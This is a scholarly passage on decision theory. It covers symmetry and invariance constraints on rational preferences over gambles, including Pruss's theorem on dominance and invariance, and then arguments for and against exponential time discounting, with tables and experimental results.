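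Here the transformation acts on states, the points where the pointer may stop. Let W(ω) be the utility that a gamble W yields in state ω. If g is a rotation, the rotated gamble Wᵍ yields W(gω) in state ω, as if someone gave the pointer an extra turn before reading off the prize. Strong invariance requires W ∼ Wᵍ for every gamble W and every rotation g. By the agent's own attitudes, a rotation gives no reason for a preference, because she believes that equal arcs are equally likely and cares about where the pointer stops only because of what she gets. Even a Humean can therefore criticise her if she pays to exchange one $100 bet for the other, since paying does not fit her beliefs and desires.

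This kind of invariance restricts how she ranks gambles but lets her assign any utilities to outcomes. Suppose $100 is worth 100 units of utility to her, and she gets a thrill worth another 5 units from winning with the pointer at north. The northern bet then has an expected utility of 105/4 and the eastern bet 100/4, so she prefers the northern one. This preference does not violate invariance, because the bets no longer yield the same utilities. A true rotation of the northern bet would move the thrill to the east along with the money. Criticising the thrill itself requires an argument about outcomes, like the one against the agent who cares which way the world points.

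### Ignorance and the division of states

The argument for indifference relies on knowing that the spinner is fair, which Laplace's rule for choice under ignorance doesn't require. Under this rule, an agent applies the principle of indifference to the states and then maximises expected utility. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives an example in which the choice under the rule depends on how the agent divides up the states. The agent chooses between options A and B, and can either leave the second state whole or split it into two states with the same payoffs.

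| Option | Payoff in S₁ | Payoff in S₂ | Expected utility with two states | Expected utility after splitting S₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | (8 + 2)/2 = 5 | (8 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4 |
| B | 1 | 7 | (1 + 7)/2 = 4 | (1 + 7 + 7)/3 = 5 |

She chooses A if she lists two states and B if she lists three, although the options have not changed. *Individual Decision Making under Uncertainty*, a chapter of Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 textbook on game theory, has a more concrete example. An observer predicting what an organism will do can list two states (it stays still or it moves) or three (it stays still, moves left or moves right). The probability that it stays still is 1/2 on the first list and 1/3 on the second. Restricting the rule to lists of equally likely states would not help much, because an observer who knew which list met that condition would hardly need the rule.

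Nothing like this happens with a spinner known to be fair. Drawing a line through the middle of the northern quarter splits one state into two, but each half has a probability of 1/8, so the value of every bet stays the same.

Dividing up the possibilities is harder when they form a continuum. The best-known example is a problem Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. In its now standard form, the task is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/2 if all distances between the chord and the centre are equally likely, 1/3 if the chord's endpoints are spread evenly round the circumference, and 1/4 if its midpoint is spread evenly over the area inside the circle.

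Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, tried to select one answer by symmetry, using what he called the method of transformation groups. Bertrand did not specify the circle's orientation, size or position, so Jaynes argued that if the problem has a definite answer, it cannot depend on any of them. Invariance under rotation and changes of size leaves only solutions in which the chord's midpoint lies within a distance s of the centre with probability (s/R)^q, where R is the radius and q is positive. A chord is longer than the triangle's side if its midpoint lies within R/2 of the centre, so the answer must be (1/2)^q. These invariances exclude Bertrand's solution of 1/3, whose distribution of midpoints does not fit (s/R)^q for any q. Requiring the same solution for a slightly displaced circle then gives q = 1 and an answer of 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws onto a five-inch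 circle on the floor, and the lengths of 128 chords agreed with this solution.

However, Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, derives all three of Bertrand's answers from the same three symmetries. Displacing the circle means different things depending on how someone draws the chord. Jaynes's straws fall regardless of where the circle is, but a person who picks a point inside the circle and draws the chord with that midpoint must first know where the circle is. Symmetry therefore gives a single answer only to someone who already knows the procedure, as the agent with the fair spinner does.

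### Relabelling and merging states

John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951, published as a book chapter in 1954) compares rules for choice under ignorance by listing axioms they might satisfy. One axiom, symmetry, makes the labels of the states irrelevant, so exchanging the payoffs in two states makes an option neither better nor worse. Another, column duplication, allows an agent to merge two states if every option has the same payoff in both. Laplace's rule satisfies symmetry but violates column duplication, as the table above shows.

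The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that satisfies both. It ranks each act by a weighted average of only its worst and best payoffs. Luce and Raiffa describe a choice with a hundred states in which one act pays 0 in the first state and 1 in the other ninety-nine, while another pays 1 in the first and 0 in the rest. Hurwicz's rule ranks them equally. Critics find the first act obviously better, but Hurwicz could answer that they are treating the ninety-nine states as jointly more probable than the one, and a completely ignorant agent has no basis for doing so.

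Gustafsson proves that an agent who accepts both axioms has to give up something else that seems reasonable. Consider three options and three states:

| Option | S₁ | S₂ | S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

When only A and B are available, S₂ and S₃ are duplicates. Merging them leaves payoffs of (2, 1) for A and (1, 2) for B, so A and B are equally good by symmetry. Swapping B's payoffs in S₁ and S₃ gives C, so B and C are equally good too. If adding an option never changes how the others compare, transitivity makes A and C equally good. But C pays more than A in S₂ and the same in the other states. Hurwicz's rule does rank A and C equally, since both have a worst payoff of 1 and a best payoff of 2. Gustafsson concludes that any plausible rule, including Laplace's, will be sensitive to how the agent divides up the states.

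An agent who knows that three states are equally likely avoids the conflict. When she merges S₂ and S₃, the merged state has probability 2/3, so she has no reason to treat it as interchangeable with S₁. Similarly, the symmetries of a fair spinner are its rotations and reflections, none of which exchanges a wide arc with a narrow one.

### Pruss's theorem

Even when a random process is known to be fair, strong invariance can conflict with strict dominance if there are infinitely many states. Strict dominance is the principle that a rational agent prefers one gamble to another if the first yields more utility in every state, and it is among the least controversial principles in decision theory. In *Strict Dominance and Symmetry* (2023), Alexander Pruss determined when the two principles are compatible.

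Let G be a group of transformations of the states, and consider all gambles whose utilities lie between some fixed limits. Pruss proved that there is a preference relation that satisfies both strict dominance and strong invariance under G if and only if

for every g in G, there are a positive whole number n and a state ω such that gⁿω = ω.

In other words, repeating any symmetry some number of times must bring at least one state back to its start. This condition holds when the number of states is finite, as with dice and roulette wheels. It also holds for a spinner if only rotations through a rational number of degrees count as symmetries. A turn of p/q degrees, where p and q are whole numbers, brings every point back to its start after 360q repetitions. The condition fails for a turn of √2 degrees, because no number of repetitions brings any point back exactly.

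The easiest failure to prove involves a lottery with one ticket for every integer, all equally likely to win. If ticket n wins, the agent receives arctan n units of utility. The arctangent function is increasing but stays between −π/2 and π/2 (about ±1.57), so the payoffs are bounded. Shifting the payoffs by one means that ticket n pays arctan(n+1). Every ticket then pays more than before. For example, ticket 0 pays 0.785 instead of 0, and ticket 10 pays 1.480 instead of 1.471. Strict dominance therefore requires the agent to prefer the shifted gamble, but strong invariance requires her to be indifferent, because the shift only renumbers equally likely tickets.

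Pruss extends the example to the spinner by arranging the points of the circle into copies of the integers.

1. Put two points in the same family if some number of √2-degree turns, in either direction, leads from one to the other. Every point belongs to exactly one family.
2. Repeated turns never return to a point they have already reached, because n·√2 is a whole multiple of 360 only if n = 0. The turns therefore arrange each family in an endless line, like the integers.
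3. Choose one point in each family to be its zero. There are infinitely many families, and no one can write down a rule for choosing. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, guarantees that such a selection exists anyway.
4. If the pointer stops n turns from the zero of its family, pay arctan n.

Another turn of √2 degrees takes the pointer from position n to position n+1 in its family. Rotating this gamble therefore improves the payoff at every point of the circle, just as shifting the tickets did. The same construction works for any symmetry no power of which fixes a state, so strict dominance and strong invariance are incompatible whenever the condition fails.

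To prove the converse, suppose the condition holds. Call W at least as good as V if there is some symmetry g such that V(ω) ≤ W(gω) for every state ω. This ranking is transitive, and it makes every gamble exactly as good as its transformed versions. Now suppose W pays more than V in every state. Then W is at least as good as V. If V were also at least as good as W, some symmetry g would give W(ω) ≤ V(gω) < W(gω) for every ω. Applying this repeatedly yields

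W(ω) < W(gω) < W(g²ω) < … < W(gⁿω).

The condition guarantees that some state ω returns to itself after n steps, so W(ω) would have to be less than itself, which is impossible. W must therefore be strictly better than V, as strict dominance requires. This ranking may leave some pairs of gambles uncompared, but a theorem by Edward Szpilrajn, which also uses the axiom of choice, shows that it can be extended to all pairs without changing the existing comparisons.

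The proof does not use probabilities, so the conflict also arises for agents who do not maximise expected utility. The same proof applies to distributions of goods in an infinite population, with people in place of states.

### Infinite sequences of coin tosses

An infinite series of coin tosses is harder to dismiss as impossible than the integer lottery, and symmetry arguments about it have a longer history. In 2007 Timothy Williamson used one against regularity, the view that every possible event has a probability above zero, even if that probability is infinitesimal. Suppose someone tosses fair coins numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and let ε be the probability that they all land heads. If we add a coin numbered 0, the probability that all the coins in the longer series land heads is ε/2. But the two series are exactly alike, since each is an endless sequence of fair tosses with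 a first member, so ε = ε/2, and therefore ε = 0.

Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument*, denies that the two events are isomorphic, Williamson's word for exactly alike in structure. Parker, in *Symmetry Arguments Against Regular Probability*, defends Williamson on the ground that Howson's objection concerns set-theoretic representations of the events. This reply has some force. A set-theoretic description records that the first series is part of the second, but it is hard to see why that should affect how likely a row of fair coins is to land heads.

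Pruss considers a sequence of coin tosses that is endless in both directions, with shifts along the sequence as the symmetries. The condition in his theorem holds because a shift leaves the sequence of all heads unchanged. Strict dominance is therefore compatible with invariance under shifts, but the slightly stronger principle of almost strict dominance is not. This principle requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if it never pays less and pays more with probability one. If a sequence doesn't repeat the same pattern throughout, no shift brings it back to itself, so the arctangent construction applies. The repeating sequences have a total probability of zero, and the gamble can pay nothing on them. Shifting this gamble by one toss then increases its payoff with probability one and never reduces it.

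An agent who accepts Williamson's claim that the two rows of coins are alike should therefore also be indifferent to the shift, so she must give up almost strict dominance. Pruss thinks she should then doubt strict dominance too. It would be odd for her to treat a gain in every state as decisive but ignore a gain in every state outside an event of probability zero, on which she loses nothing.

### Ways out of the conflict

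One response is to restrict both principles to measurable gambles. Roughly, a gamble on the spinner is measurable if the set of points where it pays more than any given amount has a well-defined length. Its expected utility is then its average payoff round the circle, which rotation doesn't change. If the rotated gamble paid more at every point, its average would be higher. So no measurable gamble with bounded payoffs can behave like the one in Pruss's construction, and an agent who ranks measurable gambles by expected utility satisfies both strict dominance and strong invariance.

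This restriction matters little in practice. To pay out on Pruss's gamble, a casino would need to know which point he had chosen as the zero of each family, and nobody can specify that choice or check the pointer's position against it. Pruss therefore suggests that decision theory might cover only gambles that someone could implement. The integer lottery needs a separate answer, because its payoff, arctan n, is explicit. One could reply that a fair lottery over all the integers is impossible. A commenter on *Domination and uniform spinners* (2022), the blog post in which Pruss first presented the spinner example, points out that the construction amounts to a way of running such a lottery. But nobody can run the lottery this way if the construction can't be implemented.

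The restriction is less attractive as a claim about probability. Goodsell and Nebel, in *Symmetry, Invariance, and Imprecise Probability*, object that every set of points, measurable or not, is surely at least as likely to contain the result as any of its subsets. Isaacs, Hájek and Hawthorne (2022), in *Non-measurability, imprecise credences, and imprecise chances*, propose giving non-measurable sets imprecise probabilities instead of none. Dorr (2024), in *Does Non-Measurability Favour Imprecision?*, replies that Isaacs, Hájek and Hawthorne's premises have implausible consequences for someone who uses repeated observations to learn whether an outcome is associated with a measurable or a non-measurable region. Anyone who extends probability to non-measurable sets also has to say how to rank bets on them, and the conflict with dominance returns.

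An agent could instead weaken dominance. One reason to do so is that the gains from shifting the integer lottery are very small. They add up to only π over all the tickets, so the average gain on the tickets from −N to N is less than π/(2N+1), which approaches zero as N grows. Pruss describes a similar gamble in which ticket n pays 1/(1+|n|). It always pays something, but its expected value is zero if every ticket has probability zero and probabilities are only finitely additive, meaning that they need not add up over infinitely many separate events. An agent who maximises expected utility would then be indifferent between this gamble and nothing.

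This defence works only when payoffs are bounded. If ticket n pays n units, the shift adds one unit to every ticket, and an agent who is indifferent to the shift ignores a guaranteed gain of one unit. She might exclude unbounded utilities anyway, because they cause other paradoxes, but she would still need a replacement for strict dominance. The obvious candidate requires only that a gamble be at least as good as another if it pays at least as much in every state. This condition is very weak, since even an agent who is indifferent between all gambles satisfies it.

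A third option is to require only weak invariance, so that rotating both gambles in a comparison never changes which is preferred. This is compatible with strict dominance. For example, an agent could rank one gamble at least as high as another only if it pays at least as much in every state. Pruss (2013), in *Linear extensions of orders invariant under abelian group actions*, proves that such a ranking extends to a complete one that is still weakly invariant, provided that applying any two of the symmetries in either order gives the same result. Rotations of a circle and shifts of the integers meet this condition.

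But a fair spinner has no preferred handedness, so the same reasoning supports weak invariance under reflections, which restores the strong version. Reflecting twice returns everything to its place, so an agent with complete and transitive preferences who is weakly invariant under reflections must be indifferent between any gamble and its mirror image. In the integer lottery, reflecting the tickets about 0 turns arctan n into arctan(−n), and reflecting them about 1/2 turns it into arctan(1−n). She is indifferent between the original gamble and each mirror image, and so between the two images. But the second image pays more than the first on every ticket, so she violates strict dominance. The same argument applies to the spinner, because any rotation consists of two reflections in lines through the centre.

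She can escape by giving up completeness and treating some gambles as incomparable with their mirror images. Pruss objects that weak invariance on its own does not capture what people mean by a fair spinner. They expect the comparison between two gambles to stay the same when only one of them is rotated. When the two gambles are identical, this expectation is strong invariance. His objection seems right, because knowing that a spinner is fair, like knowing that a coin is fair, gives her a positive reason for indifference.

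Goodsell and Nebel would keep dominance and restrict symmetry. Their main argument concerns a particle that leaves the centre of a hollow sphere in a random direction. Raphael Robinson proved in 1947 that the surface of a sphere can be divided into four sets, A, B, C and D, such that B is a rotation of B, C and D combined, and C is a rotation of A, B and C combined. If rotating a set never changes how likely the particle is to land in it, then B is as likely as B, C and D combined. Adding A to both sides makes A and B together as likely as the whole surface, so C and D together are as likely as the empty set. The same reasoning starting from C makes C and D together as likely as the whole surface. The particle would then be no more likely to hit the surface than to miss it.

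The argument assumes that adding the same separate region to both sides of a comparison never changes the comparison. Goodsell and Nebel find this assumption more secure than symmetry. But the argument does not carry over to the spinner. Stefan Banach showed in 1923 that one can assign a probability to every set of points on a circle so that rotating a set never changes its probability and the probability of two separate sets combined is the sum of their probabilities. The case against unrestricted symmetry for the spinner therefore rests on dominance. Even if Goodsell and Nebel are right to restrict symmetry, the agent should be indifferent between the two $100 bets, because the quarters of a circle are measurable and equally long.

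## Delaying every reward equally: exponential discounting

Weak invariance under delay lets an agent care when things happen, but it requires each further week of waiting to change a reward's value by the same proportion, as in exponential discounting. Many economists regard exponential discounting as the only rational way to discount the future.

### From equal delays to a constant rate

Let (x, t) be a reward x that arrives t weeks from now. In 1982 the economists Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein used the following condition, called stationarity, in a theory of preferences over dated rewards:

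(x, t) ≿ (y, r) if and only if (x, t+s) ≿ (y, r+s), for all rewards x and y and all delays s.

The agent makes both comparisons at the same moment, so stationarity is weak invariance under delay with her position in time held fixed. Suppose she values (x, t) at D(t)·u(x), where the discount function D is positive and D(0) = 1. Stationarity then determines the form of D.

1. Choose x and y so that she is indifferent between x now and y in t weeks. Then u(x) = D(t)·u(y).
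2. By stationarity, she is still indifferent if both rewards arrive s weeks later. Then D(s)·u(x) = D(s+t)·u(y).
3. Putting the first equation into the second and dividing by u(y) gives D(s+t) = D(s)·D(t).

Let δ = D(1). Then D(2) = δ², D(3) = δ³, and so on. Two half-weeks make a week, so D(½) is the square root of δ, and the same reasoning covers every fraction of a week. If D has no abrupt jumps, D(t) = δᵗ for all t.

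We don't need to assume that value has the form D(t)·u(x) if the agent ranks gambles by expected utility. If delaying every prize in two gambles never changes which gamble she prefers, her utilities before and after the delay represent the same preferences, so by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem they can differ only in their unit and zero. Getting nothing is the same after a delay, so if we set its utility to 0, the delay can only multiply her utilities by a positive factor. The agent who wanted all of history to start sooner could subtract a constant amount for each year of delay only because every world has a starting date, so no outcome was left unchanged by a delay.

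As Callender explains in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Fishburn and Rubinstein proved that stationarity and four more familiar axioms yield a utility function of the exponential form δᵗ·u(x), for any δ between 0 and 1. We can choose δ freely because rankings of single rewards don't determine it. Squaring the function, for example, gives (δ²)ᵗ·u(x)², which ranks all positive rewards in the same order with a different discount factor. Choices among gambles determine the relative sizes of u's values, and therefore δ.

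Tjalling Koopmans had stated a similar condition in 1960 for streams, which specify what the agent consumes in every period:

(c₀, c₁, c₂, …) ≿ (c₀, d₁, d₂, …) if and only if (c₁, c₂, …) ≿ (d₁, d₂, …).

If two streams have the same consumption in the first period, deleting that period and moving everything else forward doesn't change the agent's ranking. Spohn (2024), in *Indexical utility*, explains how this leads to exponential discounting when a stream's value is a sum of terms D(t)·u(cₜ). Before the deletion, the remaining periods have weights D(1), D(2), D(3), …, and afterward the same consumption has weights D(0), D(1), D(2), …. The two rankings always agree only if each weight before the deletion is the same multiple, δ, of the corresponding weight afterward, which means D(t+1) = δ·D(t). For endless streams, Koopmans's axioms also imply that many agents must be impatient.

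### $100 now or $110 in a week

Callender illustrates stationarity with a choice between $100 now and $110 in a week, followed by the same choice with both rewards delayed by another week. Suppose each dollar is worth one unit of utility. One agent halves the value of a reward for every week of waiting. Another halves it for the first week but doesn't reduce it further for the second.

| Discount factors for weeks 0, 1 and 2 | $100 now | $110 in 1 week | $100 in 1 week | $110 in 2 weeks |
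|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 100 | 55 | 50 | 27.50 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 100 | 55 | 50 | 55 |

The agent with a constant discount factor chooses the smaller sum, $100, both times. The other agent takes $100 now but would rather have $110 in two weeks than $100 in one, which violates stationarity.

Many people prefer $100 now to $120 in a week, but prefer $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year, a pattern Richard Thaler reported in 1981. A hyperbolic discount function such as D(t) = 1/(1 + 0.25t), with t in weeks, produces this pattern. It makes $120 in a week worth $96 now, less than the immediate $100. If both rewards are delayed by another year, the $100 is worth about $7.14 now and the $120 about $8.42. No exponential function can produce the reversal, because the added year reduces both values in the same proportion.

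### Why a violation of stationarity is not yet a reversal

Economists often cite a 1955 theorem by Robert Strotz as proof that anyone who discounts non-exponentially will reverse her choices and can therefore be exploited. Callender objects that a person with Thaler's pattern makes both choices today, between different pairs of rewards, so she has not reversed either one. If a year passes and she still wants to wait the extra week for $120, nobody can exploit her.

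Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates the conditions that the common reading of Strotz runs together. They concern three comparisons:

| Comparison | When the agent makes it | Smaller reward | Larger reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Today | $100 today | $110 in 1 week |
| Far | Today | $100 in 4 weeks | $110 in 5 weeks |
| Postponed | In 4 weeks | $100 that day | $110 a week after that |

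- Stationarity requires the near and far comparisons to come out the same way.
- Time invariance requires the near and postponed comparisons to come out the same way.
- Time consistency requires the far and postponed comparisons to come out the same way. These concern the same payments on the same dates.

Each condition covers all rewards, dates and delays. Stationarity means that the near and far comparisons agree, time invariance means that the near and postponed comparisons agree, and time consistency means that the far and postponed comparisons agree. Any two of these conditions imply the third, because they make two of the comparisons agree with the remaining one, and therefore with each other.

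Under time invariance, the value of a particular payment can still change as its date approaches. In Spohn's example, someone on 1 November values $100 in a week at 10. On 2 November she still values $100 in a week at 10, but she values $100 on 8 November at 11, because it is now only six days away.

Strotz's conclusion holds for an agent who is time invariant, meaning that she applies the same discount function from each new present. Suppose the agent with factors 1, 0.5 and 0.5 does this, and owns a claim to $100 in one week. Exchanging it for $110 in two weeks raises its value to her from 50 to 55, so she pays a broker $3 for the exchange. A week later, $100 immediately is worth 100 to her and $110 in a week is worth 55, so she pays $10 to reverse the exchange. She ends up with her original claim and $13 less. Callender adds that the broker has to know in advance that she will change her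 mind, and at what prices.

Suppose instead that she attaches the weights 1, 0.5 and 0.5 to three calendar dates and keeps those weights as time passes. When the second date arrives, she gives it and the third date equal weight, so she still prefers the $110. She is time consistent but does not discount exponentially. She violates time invariance, because her willingness to wait a week depends on which week it is. Some economists defend this kind of discounting. For example, a person who expects to die within 35 years might plan for a discount rate that changes with age.

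### What people do when asked twice

Most experiments on discounting record people's choices only once, so they cannot distinguish a violation of stationarity from a change of mind. Halevy had first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia fill in lists of choices on two occasions, four weeks apart. On each of a list's twelve lines, a student chose between $100 and a sum between $99 and $110 a week later. On the first occasion, the students filled in one list with the $100 available immediately and another with it available in four weeks. On the second, they filled in a new list with an immediate $100. The line on which a student switched to the later payment showed how much she required for waiting a week.

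The students also completed lists with a tenth of these amounts. Halevy paid a few students in each class according to their $100 lists and the rest according to their $10 lists. A coin toss decided whether the earlier or later answers counted for payments in weeks four and five. In a second run, Halevy lengthened the gap to five weeks, did not announce the new choice in advance, and paid only according to the later answers for those weeks.

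Janssens, Kramer and Swart, in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, ran a comparable test with 240 people from farming households in rural Nigeria. Each participant divided ten vouchers between two dates a month apart. A voucher was worth 200 naira on the later date and between 100 and 200 on the sooner one. Participants could earn at most 2,000 naira, about three days' pay. They made one division between tomorrow and a month from now, and another between two and three months from now. Two months later the interviewers returned unannounced and let them revise the second division.

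| Conditions satisfied | Halevy, $100 lists, main run (117 students) | Halevy, $100 lists, second run (59 students) | Janssens and colleagues (240 participants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 35% | 37% | 37% |
| Only time consistency | 13% | 5% | 19% |
| Only stationarity | 21% | 20% | 20% |
| Only time invariance | 10% | 10% | 24%, including those who satisfied none |
| None | 21% | 27% | (in the row above) |

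Of the 117 students in Halevy's main run, 51 violated stationarity, and 15 of those 51 were time consistent. Of the 61 who were time inconsistent, 25 had stationary preferences, so a single session would not have detected their inconsistency. Only three students fitted the textbook account, in which a stable bias towards immediate payment produces both a violation of stationarity and a later reversal. These figures treat even a one-line difference between lists as a violation. Allowing such differences raises the share of time-consistent students from 48 to 60 per cent.

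Changes in people's finances explain some of the failures of time invariance. Janssens and colleagues identified participants who had trouble borrowing and had lost more than 80 per cent of their wealth between the two visits. Of this group, 47 per cent became more impatient about the same dates despite having stationary preferences, compared with 18 per cent of the others. A farmer who has run out of cash may need the payment for food, when earlier she would have spent it on something else. Her change of plan is therefore not evidence that she is irrational or that she cares about dates as such.

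### Two kinds of temporal neutrality

If a violation of stationarity does not by itself expose an agent to exploitation, exponential discounting needs a different defence. *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* (Callender, 2023) derives stationarity from temporal neutrality, the view that the timing of a good or harm has no importance in itself. The derivation depends on the philosopher John McTaggart's 1908 distinction between whether an event is past, present or future, which changes as time passes, and whether it is earlier or later than another event, which never changes.

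1. Tensed neutrality: it should not matter whether an event is past, present or future. An agent's ranking of two dated rewards should therefore stay the same as the present moves, which is time consistency.
2. Tenseless neutrality: an event's place on the calendar should not matter. Moving the rewards and the moment of evaluation equally along the calendar should therefore leave the ranking unchanged, which is time invariance.
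3. Time consistency and time invariance together imply stationarity.
4. Stationarity and Fishburn and Rubinstein's other axioms imply exponential discounting.

Tenseless neutrality applies Leibniz's thought about creating the world a year sooner to a person's preferences. Callender had earlier based time invariance on a ban on arbitrary preferences, and time consistency on the threat of exploitation, but concluded that this case fails. The later argument replaces the threat of exploitation with a second kind of neutrality, so it does not depend on brokers who could exploit the person.

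Neutrality about time, surprisingly, leads to a theory that lets people discount the future. At date τ, an exponential discounter values a reward x on date t at δ^(t−τ)·u(x). This equals δ^t·u(x) divided by δ^τ, which is the same for every reward and so never affects her ranking. We can therefore describe her equally well as caring how far off a reward is or how early its calendar date is. On either description, she prefers to receive the same reward earlier, so its date matters to her.

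The derivation works because steps one and two use only the weak part of neutrality, that a change of date should not alter comparisons. Someone who thinks dates don't matter at all should be indifferent between the same reward on two dates, which means δ = 1. Callender accepts that this stricter neutrality would lead to a zero discount rate. The argument therefore supports exponential discounting at a positive rate only for someone who accepts the two weak conditions but rejects the stricter neutrality.

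### Varied meals, birthdays and changing selves

One of Callender's objections to the conditions concerns meals. Suppose someone prefers a menu of fish, vegetables and fish on successive days to one of vegetables, fish and vegetables. By Koopmans's condition, she should still prefer the first menu if both begin with an extra day of fish. But then she would eat fish two days running, which she may dislike because she likes variety, even if she would enjoy the second fish as much as the first, and that preference is not irrational.

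The blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* gives a similar example about wine. Someone likes a glass now and then but not every day. She had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and knows she will have some in nine days, so she wants wine today but not in ten days. Her preferences violate stationarity but not time consistency, because when the tenth day comes she will still want to go without.

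She violates time invariance only because the comparison between wine now and no wine now ignores what she drank the day before. According to the post, Halevy's definitions tacitly assume separability, meaning that the value of a reward on one day does not depend on what happens on other days. Halevy says his paper imposes no such restriction, but the post seems right. If we compare whole histories, including the past, the wine drinker can be time invariant and time consistent without being stationary. Moving a whole history keeps yesterday next to today, whereas delaying only the future rewards changes the interval between them and what came before. The case for exponential discounting is therefore limited to rewards whose value does not depend on what happens on other days.

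Birthdays pose a problem even when there is only one reward. Strotz himself gave the example of someone who wants champagne on his birthday and values it much less if it arrives late. He might prefer champagne to $50 on that day but $50 to champagne the day after. Defenders of neutrality reply that he cares about the birthday, not the date, and would want the champagne on a different day if his birthday moved. This reply depends on distinguishing pure time preferences from preferences for whatever happens at a time, and Callender doubts anyone can do this in general. *Arbitrariness Arguments against Temporal Discounting* (Smartt 2023) defends the ban on arbitrary preferences against Callender and denies that the ban applies only to pure time preferences.

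Callender is more sympathetic to a reply by the philosopher Katie Steele. She proposes that the description of an outcome should account for tastes that depend on the calendar. Champagne on a birthday and champagne the day after are then different outcomes with different utilities, and the discount function has to represent only how preferences depend on distance from the present.

This reply answers the birthday objection, but it also applies to the agent who attached fixed weights to three calendar dates, because we can describe $100 on each date as a different outcome and say that she does not discount at all. As Broome pointed out about cycles, a fine enough description of the outcomes removes the violation. On Steele's proposal, the demand for an exponential form therefore rules out only preferences that shift as the present moves, and these are the ones a broker could exploit.

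Changes of taste cast doubt on time consistency. Callender's favourite ice cream used to be coffee and is now chocolate, and the earlier preference gives no reason to order coffee today. One could reply that Callender's ultimate preference, for whatever will be most enjoyable at the time, has stayed the same, but an economist who may always appeal to a hidden ultimate preference can never find anyone who violates the theory. Callender suggests restricting the argument to people with stable preferences, which is sensible but leaves out many of the long-term decisions for which people use discounting.

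### Adding discounters with different rates

Even when two people each discount exponentially, the sum of their utilities usually does not. Suppose they value a reward equally when it is immediate, but one has a weekly discount factor of 0.5 and the other 0.9. Their average discount function is

D(t) = (0.5ᵗ + 0.9ᵗ)/2.

This gives D(1) = 0.7 and D(2) = 0.53, whereas an exponential function with D(1) = 0.7 would give D(2) = 0.49. The pair becomes more patient about rewards further away, because the impatient person's share of the total shrinks faster. The same happens with any two different factors δ₁ and δ₂ and any positive weights w₁ and w₂. An exponential function satisfies D(0)·D(2) = D(1)², but for the weighted sum

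D(0)·D(2) − D(1)² = w₁w₂(δ₁ − δ₂)²,

which is greater than zero.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies this to one person who chooses between work and play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a daily discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a factor of 0.9. Adding the two gives these values:

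| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow she faces the same values and puts off work for another day. She ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose that each objective and the combined ranking satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and are time consistent, that every objective counts, and that the combined ranking is indifferent whenever every objective is. If values cannot depend on the past, no method of combining objectives meets these requirements for every set of discount factors. The solution is to let the weights depend on the past, which is what "non-Markovian" means in the title. After each day, the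 person multiplies each objective's weight by its discount factor, so tomorrow play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Playing once more and then working is then worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, while starting work is worth 2.70, so she keeps to her plan. Her preferences are therefore time consistent, but they are not time invariant because the weights change from day to day.

The same reweighting occurs when someone is unsure how risky it is to wait. Halevy gives this as one explanation for students who were time consistent but not stationary. Suppose a student thinks an experimenter's promise is equally likely to have a 50 or a 90 per cent chance of surviving each week. Her chance of being paid after t weeks is the average D(t) above. If the promise survives the first week, she updates her odds on the two possibilities from 1:1 to 0.5:0.9 and becomes more willing to wait, as she could have predicted.

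Some people discount the future because their future selves will be less closely connected to them. The standard version of this argument gives psychological continuity and psychological connectedness as two reasons to care about the future. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, argues that it can justify only an exploitable form of discounting. This could happen if, for example, one reason keeps a constant weight of 0.5 and the other starts at 0.5 and shrinks by a tenth each year, because the total, 0.5 + 0.5·0.9ᵗ, is not exponential.

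Governments have to combine discount rates when they evaluate projects such as cutting carbon emissions. In a survey of economists that Martin Weitzman published in 2001, the average recommended rate was 3.96 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points. A benefit of $1 million in a hundred years is worth about $362,000 today at a rate one standard deviation below the average, and about $1,300 at a rate one standard deviation above it. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (Dong-Xuan and Bich, 2024) reviews several ways to combine such rates. One requires only that the planner be time consistent, which again means giving up time invariance.

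Dong-Xuan and Bich propose weakening the invariance condition instead. They require only that a project that improves on the status quo would still improve on it if it started one period later. A planner who satisfies this condition and some standard axioms can consider many discount factors at once. She values a stream of utilities x₀, x₁, x₂, … at the minimum, over all δ from 0 up to but not including 1, of

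(1 − δ)(x₀ + δx₁ + δ²x₂ + …) + c(δ),

where c(δ) is a penalty that is larger for discount factors she finds less plausible. If she gives some factors no penalty and excludes the rest, she accepts a project only when it is worthwhile at every factor on her list. Delaying it by a period multiplies its value at each factor by a number that is not negative, so it never becomes harmful. But the delay can change which of two good projects she prefers, so she is not stationary.

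### The rates that remain

Stationarity allows any utilities for immediate rewards and any positive discount factor δ. Economists usually state the discount rate ρ instead, where δ = 1/(1 + ρ). Stationarity requires ρ to be constant, but it can be positive, zero or negative. Fishburn and Rubinstein restrict δ to values below 1 because they separately assume that people are impatient.

An agent who halves the value of rewards for every week of delay therefore satisfies the condition, even though $100 in a year is worth about two trillionths of a cent to her now. She may spend all her money in one weekend without departing from a plan. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons would have criticised her for letting time affect her choices at all, but that criticism requires strong invariance.

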